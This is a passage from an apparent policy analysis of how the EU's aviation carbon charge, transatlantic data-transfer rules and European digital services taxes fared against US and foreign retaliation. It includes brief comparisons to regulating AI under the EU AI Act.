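The Commission called its proposal "stopping the clock". The EU would exempt flights between Europe and the rest of the world for a year while ICAO negotiated, but keep charging all airlines, including foreign ones, for flights within Europe. Airlines had been due to hand in their first allowances in April 2013, so the EU backed down before it had collected any for a long-haul flight. Connie Hedegaard, the climate commissioner, said the charge would return "automatically" if the negotiations failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Update on Controlling Greenhouse Gases from International Aviation* (2012) lists three conditions EU officials had set earlier that year for giving up the charge: a global scheme had to cut emissions by more than the ETS did alone, contain targets and measures, and treat all airlines alike.

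The charge did not return. In October 2013 ICAO's members agreed only to design a scheme by 2016. The Commission then proposed charging only for the part of each flight inside European airspace, which would have removed the disputed part of the charge. The European Parliament and the member states instead kept the full exemption and have since extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2026.

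ICAO adopted its scheme, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), in 2016. Airlines can emit any amount, but they must offset emissions above a baseline by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. Participation is voluntary from 2021 to 2026 and mandatory for most countries from 2027. By January 2026, 130 countries had joined, including the United States but not China or India.

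CORSIA is weaker than the charge it replaced, mainly because its baseline is much higher. From 2013, free allowances would have covered 82% of a cap set at 95% of 2004–2006 emissions:

0.82 × 0.95 ≈ 78% of 2004–2006 emissions

Under the European charge, airlines as a group would have paid for emissions above 78% of the 2004–2006 level. Under CORSIA, they pay for emissions above 85% of the 2019 level, which was set after years of growth in air traffic. Suppose emissions on the same routes rose by a third, from 100 units in 2004–2006 to 133 in 2019, and stayed there. Airlines would have paid for 55 units (133 − 78) under the European charge, but only 20 (133 − 113) under CORSIA.

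The offsets they buy are also less reliable than European allowances. Allowances come out of a capped total, so when an airline uses one, somebody else must emit less. An offset helps the climate only if the emissions cut it funds would not have happened anyway. The difference was smaller in 2012, when the EU let airlines use some credits from projects in developing countries.

Offsets are also cheaper than ETS allowances. The consultancy CE Delft estimated that extending the ETS to all flights to and from Europe would cut emissions by 6.6 million tonnes in 2030 by raising fares and reducing demand. According to the campaign group T&E, 68% of emissions from flights leaving Europe in 2025 carried no carbon price. Airlines paid an average of €23 a tonne across all emissions from those flights, when the ETS price was €73.

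CORSIA covers flights that the EU never could, such as those between Los Angeles and Tokyo, and this might eventually make up for its lower price per tonne. But airlines do not have to hand in their first offsets until 2028, about fifteen years after they would have handed in their first European allowances.

### The 2026 review

EU law required the Commission to assess ICAO's CORSIA scheme by 1 July 2026 and, if it was too weak, to propose extending the ETS to departing long-haul flights "as appropriate", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. On 17 July the Commission concluded that ICAO had not yet strengthened the scheme enough, but it proposed to bring back only part of the charge.

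Nothing would change in 2027 and 2028. From 2029 to 2032 the ETS would cover flights that leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and land within 5,000 km of Frankfurt, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026). Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA. In 2032 the Commission would assess CORSIA again and could drop the extension or propose to cover all departing flights.

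The circle includes Istanbul, Dubai and Doha but no airport in the United States, China or India, the three countries that resisted hardest in 2012. The SASHA Coalition, which campaigns for cleaner aviation, attributed the omission to "geopolitical caution" in *EU ETS proposal*, and the American Action Forum also thinks the Commission deliberately avoided a confrontation with Washington. European airlines and manufacturers had warned in June that a wider charge could start a trade war, according to Euronews (2026). The climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said the charge was being extended because some countries subsidise their airlines in ways that Europe doesn't, S&P Global reported. That may explain why the Commission wanted to include the Gulf's large hubs, but not why it left out New York. T&E calculates in *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* that 47% of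 European aviation would remain exempt.

The proposal spared the largest countries but still met resistance from others. Lecca (2026) reported in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* that ICAO objected the day the proposal was made, saying it would undermine the "only globally harmonized measure" on aviation emissions. Corry (2026) reported in *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan* that Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, opposed the extension at an ICAO conference in Montréal. These states want CORSIA to remain the only scheme for international flights. In 2012 the EU could answer such objections by pointing out that no global scheme existed, but its opponents can now cite CORSIA, which the EU helped to create.

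The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal. If they don't agree on a new exemption before the current one lapses at the end of 2026, the ETS will legally cover all long-haul flights again from January. Airlines would not owe allowances for 2027 until 2028, so lawmakers would have time to restore the exemption retroactively.

### Did retaliation gut the rule?

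Retaliation succeeded in stopping enforcement of the charge on long-haul flights. The directive still formally covers these flights, but the EU suspended the charge nine months after China's ban, and CORSIA has not met the first of the three conditions for giving up the charge. The EU may also have acted for domestic reasons, since European airlines and Airbus wanted the suspension too. But Airbus's opposition was partly a result of the retaliation, because it lobbied against the charge when China threatened its orders.

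Yet without the charge there might be no global scheme. ICAO had ruled out emissions trading in 2004 and sped up its work on a global measure in October 2011, less than three months before the charge took effect. Opponents and supporters of the charge both see a connection. In *Europe and the ETS*, Owens Thomsen (2026), the chief economist of the airlines' association IATA, credits Europe with helping to produce CORSIA. IATA now wants CORSIA to be the only scheme, so it has an interest in praising CORSIA. But the Environmental Defense Fund, which defended the charge in court against IATA, had already called it the "one lever" that moved ICAO after 15 years of inaction, in *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution*.

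Each reading is right about a different stage of the dispute. The threat of the charge got governments to negotiate, and resistance to it then helped weaken the agreement. The EU handed the problem to an organisation whose members included the resisting states, so it needed their consent to any scheme. It also gave up most of its bargaining power when negotiations began. Hedegaard's plan for the charge to return automatically might have kept up the pressure, but every extension of the exemption made that return less believable. A government that suspends an AI safety duty while waiting for an international standard would run the same risk.

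The next real test would come if the EU extends the charge to transatlantic flights after the 2032 review. The American Action Forum thinks the US transportation secretary would then very likely use the 2012 Act, and American airlines would have to break either European or American law to keep flying to Europe.

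## Litigation over transfers of personal data

EU lawmakers could suspend the carbon charge on long-haul flights because no court required them to collect it, but they have had less freedom over personal data sent to the United States. The European Commission has approved those transfers three times, and the EU's Court of Justice cancelled the first two approvals after an Austrian law student complained about Facebook. American officials could bargain with the Commission, which wanted the transfers to continue, but they could not bargain with the student or the judges.

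### How EU law follows the data

The EU has restricted exports of personal data since 1995, so that companies cannot escape its privacy rules by sending data abroad. The current law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and binds foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Data may leave the EU only if the exporter can show that it will stay protected.

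The easiest way to transfer personal data out of the EU is under an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Without one, exporters mostly use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-written terms in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data. These clauses bind only the parties that sign them, so they cannot stop an intelligence agency that has legal power to demand the data from the recipient. National regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for illegal transfers.

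The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Commission has only ever approved transfers to American companies that publicly promise to follow a set of privacy principles. Bloomberg Law's *How EU–US Data Privacy Plan Might Fare in CJEU Appeal* (2025) calls the current version of this arrangement a "self-certification system". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break their promise. More than 4,000 companies joined the first version, Safe Harbour, which the Commission approved in 2000.

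Most extraterritorial rules require a foreign company to change something it controls. The transfer rules also depend on what a foreign government's intelligence agencies are allowed to do, which in Facebook's case is set by American surveillance law that the company cannot change.

### Schrems I and the end of Safe Harbour

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' messages from companies including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Its legal basis was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies target foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. A special court approves the general procedures each year but does not review each target.

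Max Schrems, a law student, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner that Facebook's Dublin subsidiary was sending its European users' data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate because the European Commission had already approved the Safe Harbour framework for such transfers. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

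In October 2015 the Court held that national regulators must examine such complaints even when an adequacy decision exists, although only the Court can annul the decision. It interpreted "adequate" protection as "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. Safe Harbour did not meet this standard because American security law took precedence over its principles, and the Commission had never established that this law had limits. The Court also said that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that people need some legal means to see, correct or erase data about them. Before the ruling, the American government had protested that PRISM targeted particular accounts and was not indiscriminate.

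The United States had already changed some of its rules by then. In January 2014, after the outcry over Snowden's documents, President Obama issued a directive that limited bulk collection to six purposes and extended some privacy protections to foreigners. After the ruling, Congress passed the Judicial Redress Act of 2016, which lets citizens of approved countries sue American agencies over some misuse of their records, with broad exceptions for intelligence. Countries must allow commercial data transfers to the United States to be approved, so the EU would put its citizens' new right at risk if it cut off transfers. The State Department also appointed an ombudsperson to handle foreigners' complaints about surveillance. The Commission approved a second arrangement, Privacy Shield, on this basis in July 2016.

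### Schrems II and the American review court

Schrems had meanwhile revised his complaint because Facebook was relying on standard contractual clauses. The Court of Justice ruled on it in July 2020 and annulled Privacy Shield as well. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both annulments to surveillance and the lack of redress. In the 2020 judgment, the Court found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that Obama's directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court. It also found that the ombudsperson was part of the State Department and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

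The annulment took effect immediately. The contractual clauses remained available, but the Court required companies to check whether the law of the receiving country would let the recipient comply with them. If not, companies had to add protection, such as encryption, or stop the transfer. If they did neither, the regulator had to stop it.

President Joe Biden responded with Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. It adopts the Court's vocabulary by requiring surveillance to be necessary for a recognised intelligence priority and proportionate to it. The order and a regulation by the attorney general also set up a Data Protection Review Court, as eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* describes.

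A European who suspects illegal surveillance complains to the data regulator at home, which forwards the complaint to Washington. An official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates first. The complainant can then appeal to the review court, where a special advocate represents the complainant's interests before three judges from outside the government. Their decisions bind the intelligence agencies. But the complainant never learns whether any surveillance took place, only that the judges either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

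The Commission approved the third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. The executive order lets the attorney general decide which countries' citizens can use the review court and remove a country that stops permitting commercial transfers, a threat like the one in the 2016 Act.

### Meta's fine and the flow of data

In May 2023, two months before the new approval, Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for the transfers it had continued since Schrems II, the largest fine in the GDPR's history. The Irish regulator had wanted only to order Meta to stop the transfers, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, made it impose a fine too. The fine was about 1% of Meta's 2022 revenue of $117 billion, and the legal maximum was 4%.

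The order to stop the transfers could have cost Meta far more. Meta had five months to comply and had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. The new framework took effect about three months before the deadline, and Meta switched to it without ever having to suspend its transfers.

Transatlantic data flows as a whole never stopped. For nine months after Schrems I and almost three years after Schrems II, about a third of the time since October 2015, no general EU approval for transfers to the United States was in force. Most companies kept transferring data under contractual clauses, often without knowing whether this was legal. Regulators did stop some smaller flows. In 2021 Portugal's regulator gave the national statistics office 12 hours to stop sending census data to the United States through the American company Cloudflare. In early 2022 the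 Austrian and French regulators found that particular websites were breaking the law by using Google Analytics, a tool that counts and tracks visitors.

The interruptions thus mainly affected organisations that could change supplier, while Facebook, the company at the centre of both cases, kept operating. A regulator could expect little public anger for cutting off a website's visitor statistics, but much more for shutting down Facebook.

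### The Latombe appeal

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, brought the first challenge to the Data Privacy Framework. Allioui (2025) notes in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* that he sued as a private individual, although he sits on the board of France's data regulator. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case in September 2025. It found that the American review judges were sufficiently protected because the attorney general can dismiss them only for cause and may not interfere with their work. It also held that agencies need no prior approval for bulk collection if judges can review it afterwards.

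The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission approved the framework, so its judgment did not cover anything President Donald Trump had done since. The court also ruled on the merits without first deciding whether Latombe was entitled to sue, as Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble not this time* (2025) explains. The Court of Justice could still decide that he was not, which would end the appeal without testing the framework. Schrems avoided this problem because his cases came through the Irish courts.

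Latombe appealed in October 2025 on four grounds (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025). He argues that the review judges are not independent, that an executive text cannot establish a proper court, that bulk collection needs prior approval, and that the president can secretly add to the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk. The United States supported the Commission in the General Court and is a party to the appeal. In June 2026 the Court of Justice let Microsoft join on the Commission's side too (Newman, *Microsoft allowed to intervene in EU-US data transfer framework appeal*, 2026). The United States, though it resists EU rules, is therefore defending an EU decision against a European politician, alongside one of its largest companies.

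*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that Latombe was still waiting for a ruling in November 2026, when more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court had allowed the president to dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. EU treaty law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and the Commission's approval of the framework refers to the FTC 259 times, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. noyb, a privacy group chaired by Schrems, wants the Commission to withdraw the approval.

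The European Data Protection Board asked the Commission in July to review the framework. An American official told a privacy conference in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and a Commission official added that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government surveillance. The FTC's role is indeed commercial, but the review court's independence is also vulnerable because it rests on an executive order that Trump can change. Jeanne Bossi Malafosse notes in *Appeal seeking annulment of the Data Privacy Framework dismissed* that the Commission can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if American law changes. The Commission has shown no wish to do so. Schrems is preparing a third case, which may force a decision on the framework before the Commission acts.

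### Microsoft's Irish emails and the CLOUD Act

The United States can also be the country applying its law to data held abroad. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant in a drug investigation for the emails of a Microsoft customer, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not reach Ireland and that investigators should ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty. The American government replied that Microsoft could retrieve the emails from within the United States.

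A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court. The EU announced it would file a submission, according to The Star's *EU to intervene in Microsoft’s US Supreme Court data protection case* (2017). But in March 2018, before the justices ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dropped the case because nothing remained to decide.

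Article 48 of the GDPR allows EU courts and authorities to recognise or enforce a foreign order to disclose personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. It still permits transfers allowed elsewhere in the GDPR, such as those needed for important reasons of public interest. It therefore works rather like a blocking statute with exceptions. Its history also shows that the United States could influence the Commission. The Financial Times reported in 2013 that officials had dropped a similar clause from an early draft after American lobbying. The European Parliament put it back after Snowden's disclosures.

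The CLOUD Act provides a way to avoid the conflict, but only for countries that sign an agreement with the United States. Providers can then answer each government's orders directly, and can ask an American judge to cancel a warrant that conflicts with the other country's law. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The EU began negotiating in 2019 and had no agreement six years later.

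The EU's maximum penalty, 4% of annual revenue, can be far larger than the German fine of €500,000 for obeying American sanctions. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, it would be about $11 billion. But no regulator has announced a fine against a company for obeying a CLOUD Act warrant, and an American company that defies one faces court action in the United States. Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee French data against foreign access, according to Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access*.

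### The British order to Apple

Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting in Apple's iCloud storage service, keeps encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read most of their backups and photos, even with a warrant. According to press reports collected in Tsai's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026), Britain issued a secret order against the setting in January 2025, and the order covered Apple's users worldwide. It was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators.

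Apple responded in February by withdrawing the setting from new users in Britain. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) explains that this geofencing appears to have satisfied the order in Britain. It could not satisfy a demand for access to everyone else's data. Apple also sued.

The American response was unusually direct. Trump compared the British policy to China's, and Tulsi Gabbard, then his intelligence director, ordered a legal review. One possible problem was the CLOUD Act agreement, which does not let Britain use its orders to target Americans. In July an official in Britain's technology department told the Financial Times that the interior ministry was "basically going to have to back down". A tribunal judgment later quoted the remark (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain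 had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

The British government kept its demand for British data. The Financial Times reported in October that the government had issued a second order in September, and quoted senior British figures as saying Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) cites a timeline by the campaign group Privacy International, which believes this order covers only Britain. The text of the British law never changed. American pressure seems to have narrowed the law's use until American users were safe, and then to have stopped.

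The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after these changes, and Apple filed another in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) note in *The Ticker Tape* that no court had previously disclosed such a notice against the British government's wishes. The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, but expect to do so in the first half of 2027. In late November, new users in Britain still could not turn the setting on.

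### Bargaining around a court

British ministers issued the order to Apple, so they could narrow it when the vice-president complained, which took about seven months. The Commission had no such power over Schrems's cases. Schrems did not need its permission to sue, had no exports to lose, and relied on rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which only a treaty change approved by every member state could remove. A US tariff would have punished the Commission even though it already agreed with Washington about the result.

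The governments therefore negotiated a new arrangement each time, and the next challenger had to start again. Biden and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the outline of the third arrangement in March 2022, on the same day as a deal to send more American gas to Europe after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The timing suggests that the two deals were linked, but it doesn't prove that either side traded one for the other.

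Sceptics think the new arrangements mostly buy time. Privacy Shield lasted four years, and the Data Privacy Framework has lasted more than three. After the Latombe judgment, Schrems said in noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers* that the Commission "may have gained another year", and his group calls the third deal largely a copy of the first two. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024 without giving Europeans the right to challenge it in an ordinary court, and in 2024 it widened the range of companies that must cooperate. The number of Section 702 targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024, according to the American intelligence agencies' transparency reports, though these counts do not show whether each target was justified.

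Palmer and Benn (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows*, argue instead that the review court and the other safeguards are real changes in American law. Microsoft depends on the framework, but the sequence of events supports their argument. The 2022 order followed the Court's second ruling and answered its specific objections. Because the order gave rights to foreigners, it had no obvious American constituency, and it is hard to explain without the litigation. Few other cases offer such clear evidence that an EU rule changed how another government regulates itself.

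The litigation could not make the change permanent, because a president issued the 2022 order and a later one can withdraw it, though doing so would endanger the transfers that American companies want to keep. The economic value of those transfers led Washington to offer concessions, but it also gave the Commission and some regulators a reason to accept weaker ones than the Court had asked for.

The sequence also depended on Schrems having a right to complain and then to sue the regulator that ignored him. The AI Act gives outsiders much less say in enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Commission enforces those rules, and companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about its developer, but ordinary users do not. If American pressure persuaded the Commission to leave a developer alone,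 a private citizen would find it harder to bring the matter to court.

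## Digital services taxes and Section 301 tariffs

Governments have more freedom to settle disputes over taxes than over personal data, because a parliament that introduces a tax can repeal it, whereas in the data disputes one student could keep going back to court after governments had settled. Over the past decade, several countries began taxing the digital revenue of large technology companies, most of them American, and the United States threatened those countries with tariffs. Canada and India repealed their taxes, while Britain and France kept theirs. The United States has imposed tariffs over some of these taxes but has never collected them.

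### What the taxes cover

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or a factory. A search engine with little taxable presence in France can still earn large sums from advertisers who want to reach French users. A digital services tax (DST) avoids this limit by taxing the revenue that a company earns from users in the country, wherever the company is based.

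France has charged a 3% digital services tax since January 2019. It applies to online advertising that uses data about the people who see it, and to platforms that connect users with each other, such as Airbnb and eBay. It does not apply to a shop's online sales of its own stock. A corporate group owes the tax only if its annual revenue from the taxed services exceeds €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

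The *Report on France's Digital Services Tax* (2019) from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles American trade disputes, lists 27 groups that were likely to owe the tax. Of these, 17 were American and one, the advertising company Criteo, was French. Eight of the nine groups in advertising were American.

The thresholds cause much of this imbalance because they count only revenue from the taxed services. The supermarket chain Carrefour had revenue of €78 billion in 2018 and ran online marketplaces, but those marketplaces were too small to reach the thresholds. France based its tax on a 2018 European Commission plan for an EU-wide DST, which would have counted a company's total worldwide revenue, bringing companies like Carrefour closer to paying. That plan needed the consent of every member state, and Ireland, Sweden and Denmark opposed it.

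French officials said the thresholds protected start-ups, which is an ordinary reason to exempt small companies. But that does not explain why France stopped counting total revenue, a change that mainly helped large companies with small digital businesses. French ministers also called the measure the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, which made it much easier for the United States to argue that the tax discriminated against American companies.

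USTR also objected to taxing revenue instead of profit, because this hits companies with thin margins hardest:

share of profit taken = tax rate ÷ profit margin

A 3% DST takes 10% of the profit of a company with a 30% margin, but 60% of the profit of a company with a 5% margin. A company that makes a loss still has to pay. French law lets companies deduct the DST from their taxable profits, but this only helps companies with enough taxable profit in France.

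### How Section 301 works

Anyone with an interest in the matter can petition for a Section 301 investigation, and USTR has 45 days to decide whether to open one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). USTR can also start a case without a petition, as it did against France.

At the start of a case, USTR must ask the foreign government for consultations. It must also publish a notice and let the public comment and speak at a hearing. If the case involves no trade agreement, USTR has 12 months from the start to decide whether the practice meets the legal tests and how to respond.

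Section 301 requires USTR to act if a foreign government's practice violates a trade agreement, or if it burdens American commerce and is "unjustifiable", meaning that it breaches America's international legal rights. USTR may choose to act if a practice burdens American commerce and is "unreasonable or discriminatory". Discrimination includes treating American companies worse than the country's own companies or those of other foreign countries. A practice is unreasonable if it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable", even if it breaks no international rule.

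This last test could easily cover an AI law. USTR would only have to show that the EU AI Act is unfair and burdens American commerce, which the statute defines to include services. It would not have to show that the Act violates a treaty.

USTR can respond with tariffs, restrictions on services, the withdrawal of trade concessions or a binding agreement with the other government. It must normally act within 30 days of deciding to, but it can delay for up to 180 days (Kelley Drye, *What You Need to Know About USTR's New Section 301 Forced Labor*, 2026). This lets it announce a tariff and negotiate before the tariff takes effect. An action ends after four years unless someone asks USTR to continue it.

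### The duty on French goods

USTR opened its case against France on 10 July 2019, two weeks before President Emmanuel Macron signed the tax into law. After consultations between the two governments in November, USTR found in December that the tax was discriminatory and unreasonable, and proposed duties of up to 100% on French goods, including cheese, sparkling wine and handbags. Americans imported about $2.4 billion of the listed goods a year, according to EY (2020). France then suspended collection of the tax while the two sides negotiated, and the United States held back the duties.

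The talks produced no settlement. On 10 July 2020, the last day of the 12 months, USTR announced a duty of 25% on a shorter list of goods. USTR's *Notice of Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2020) puts American imports of these goods at about $1.3 billion in 2019, and sets out how USTR chose that amount. It estimated that American companies would earn $15 billion from the taxed services in 2020, and aimed for a duty that would raise a comparable but somewhat smaller sum than the tax:

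French tax on American companies = 3% × $15 billion = $450 million

American duty on French goods = 25% × $1.3 billion = $325 million

In practice, the duty would have raised less, since Americans would have bought fewer French handbags at higher prices. Even equal sums would not have meant equal harm, because American importers would have paid the duty and French manufacturers would have lost sales, while the French treasury would have kept the whole tax.

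USTR suspended the duty for 180 days, until 6 January 2021. France resumed collecting its tax in late 2020, but USTR suspended the duty indefinitely instead of letting it take effect. USTR explained in *Suspension of Tariff Action in France Digital Services Tax Investigation* (2021) that it wanted to coordinate its response with its investigations of similar taxes elsewhere.

### Six more tariffs and a truce

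USTR had opened those investigations in June 2020, against nine countries and the EU. In March 2021 it dropped the four covering Brazil, the Czech Republic, Indonesia and the EU, saying none of them had put a tax into effect. Some of these governments may have held back because of the investigations, but the EU's plan had already failed for lack of unanimity.

In June 2021 USTR imposed 25% duties on goods from the other six countries and suspended them the same day. WilmerHale's *USTR Completes Section 301 Investigations of Digital Services Taxes in Six Jurisdictions* (2021) gives the value of the goods and the most that USTR expected each tax to cost American companies in a year. Multiplying the value of the goods by 25% gives the expected duty:

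| Country | Goods covered | Duty at 25% | Tax on American companies | Duty as share of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (2020) | $1,300m | $325m | $450m | 72% |
| Italy | $386m | $97m | $140m | 69% |
| Britain | $887m | $222m | $325m | 68% |
| India | $119m | $30m | $55m | 54% |
| Spain | $324m | $81m | $155m | 52% |
| Turkey | $310m | $78m | $160m | 48% |
| Austria | $65m | $16m | $45m | 36% |

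In every case the duty was smaller than the tax, so a finance minister who compared only these two amounts would have kept the tax. USTR had no such amount on which to base a tariff when it considered other kinds of regulation, and it would have none for an AI safety rule, because the rule's cost to developers is hard to measure. It could therefore choose a much larger tariff and still call it proportionate.

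The duties gave the United States something to trade in negotiations at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates international tax rules. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a two-part plan. Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits. Pillar One would have replaced DSTs with a tax on part of the profits of the world's largest and most profitable companies, those with turnover above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, according to Digital Policy Alert.

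Pillar One would have let the countries where a company's customers live tax a quarter of its profit above 10% of its revenue. If a company had revenue of €100 billion and profit of €30 billion, €20 billion of its profit would be above that threshold, and those countries would share the right to tax €5 billion. A country with 4% of the company's sales could tax €200 million of that at its normal rate. Unlike a digital services tax, Pillar One would have covered large companies in most industries.

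Two weeks later the United States reached a truce with Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain. The UK government's *Joint statement* says the five could keep their DSTs until Pillar One took effect, and the United States would drop its tariffs. If a company paid more in DST before then than it would have owed under Pillar One, it could subtract the difference from its later Pillar One tax. For example, a company that paid €100 million in DST over two years, and then owed €20 million a year under Pillar One, would have a credit of €60 million. India and Turkey made similar deals in November.

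Pillar One never took effect. The draft treaty required ratification by the home countries of most of the companies it covered, and so many of those companies were American that it could not enter into force without the United States. To ratify it, the United States needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, where Republicans opposed the plan. The governments extended the truce from the end of 2023 to June 2024, then let it lapse. President Trump withdrew the United States from the OECD plan in 2025.

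The airline dispute also ended in talks at an international body, but the EU suspended its carbon charge during those talks and got a weaker scheme in return. The five European governments kept collecting their DSTs while they negotiated. When the talks failed, they still had the revenue, and the United States had already dropped its tariffs.

### Section 899 and the G7

The House of Representatives then threatened foreign investors in a budget bill it passed in May 2025. Section 899 of the bill would have raised American tax rates by five percentage points a year for people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", including DSTs. A French investor who paid 15% on American dividends would have paid 20% in the first year and eventually as much as 50%.

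The bill also targeted a rule in Pillar Two that lets other countries collect extra tax from a company whose profits are taxed too lightly at home. On 28 June the G7 announced that American companies would be exempt from the main Pillar Two rules, and Congress removed Section 899 from the bill. The wider group of countries at the OECD adopted the exemption in January 2026.

This is good evidence that the threat worked against the minimum tax, because the concession came five weeks after the House vote and gave Washington what it had asked for. But the G7 promised only further discussion of DSTs. The United States also had reason to settle, because Wall Street had warned that Section 899 would drive foreign investors away.

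### Canada and India

Canada enacted its digital services tax in June 2024. The tax was 3% of revenue above $20 million a year from Canadian users, with back payments to 2022, according to Zawya's *Canada rescinds digital services tax in bid to advance trade talks*. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks, called the tax a "blatant attack" and promised a new tariff within a week. Two days later Canada announced it was rescinding the tax. The Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) said the decision was meant to support the talks.

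The threat clearly caused the withdrawal. Ten days earlier, Canada's finance minister had said that the tax would go ahead. Canadian business groups had disliked the tax for years without getting it repealed. The United States secured the withdrawal without a Section 301 investigation, whereas it had spent a year investigating France's tax without getting that tax withdrawn.

Canada's concession was also unusually complete. Parliament approved the repeal in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) backdates the repeal to 20 June 2024, as if the tax had never existed. Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Set to Complete Refunds of Defunct Digital Services Tax* (2026) reported in April that the tax authority had refunded companies about C$647 million.

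Canada got little for this. The talks resumed but did not produce a deal by their July deadline. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, and in October Trump broke off the talks again, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

India's retreat was slower, and its cause is less clear. India had charged foreign companies 6% on online advertising since 2016 and 2% on online sales since 2020. Indian companies did not pay either levy, so the American claim of discrimination was stronger than it was against France. India abolished the 2% levy in August 2024, soon after its truce with the United States lapsed. It abolished the 6% levy in April 2025, while it was negotiating a trade deal and Trump was preparing new tariffs.

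American pressure is the most likely reason for the timing of the second repeal. But Indian companies had also complained that the 2% levy was vague and hard to apply, and India had already promised to give it up under Pillar One. The concession did not protect Indian exporters: by the end of August 2025 the United States was charging a 50% tariff on many Indian goods, half of which was a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil.

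### Britain and France

Britain charges a 2% tax on the revenue that search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax raised about £800 million in the 2024–25 financial year. Ministers considered changing it during trade talks with the United States in the spring of 2025, but the deal they signed in May left it unchanged. Britain instead gave American beef and ethanol better access to its market, and the United States kept its general tariff on British goods at 10%, the lowest rate it offered any country. Britain kept its tax and still faced lower tariffs than Canada or India, which had repealed theirs. However, Britain had an advantage unrelated to the tax, because by American figures the United States sells more goods to Britain than it buys from Britain.

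France faced domestic pressure to raise its digital services tax. The National Assembly voted in October 2025 to double the rate to 6%, although the economy minister warned of American retaliation. The increase failed a month later, when the Assembly rejected the whole part of the budget that contained it, but France kept the 3% tax.

EU membership gives France some protection. The Commission negotiates trade agreements for all 27 member states, but national parliaments decide on taxes such as the DST, so the Commission could not offer to repeal the French one. The deal that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and Trump agreed in July 2025 capped most tariffs on European goods at 15% but did not cover digital taxes, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But the United States can still impose a tariff on French goods alone, as it planned to in 2020.

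### The threats of 2025 and 2026

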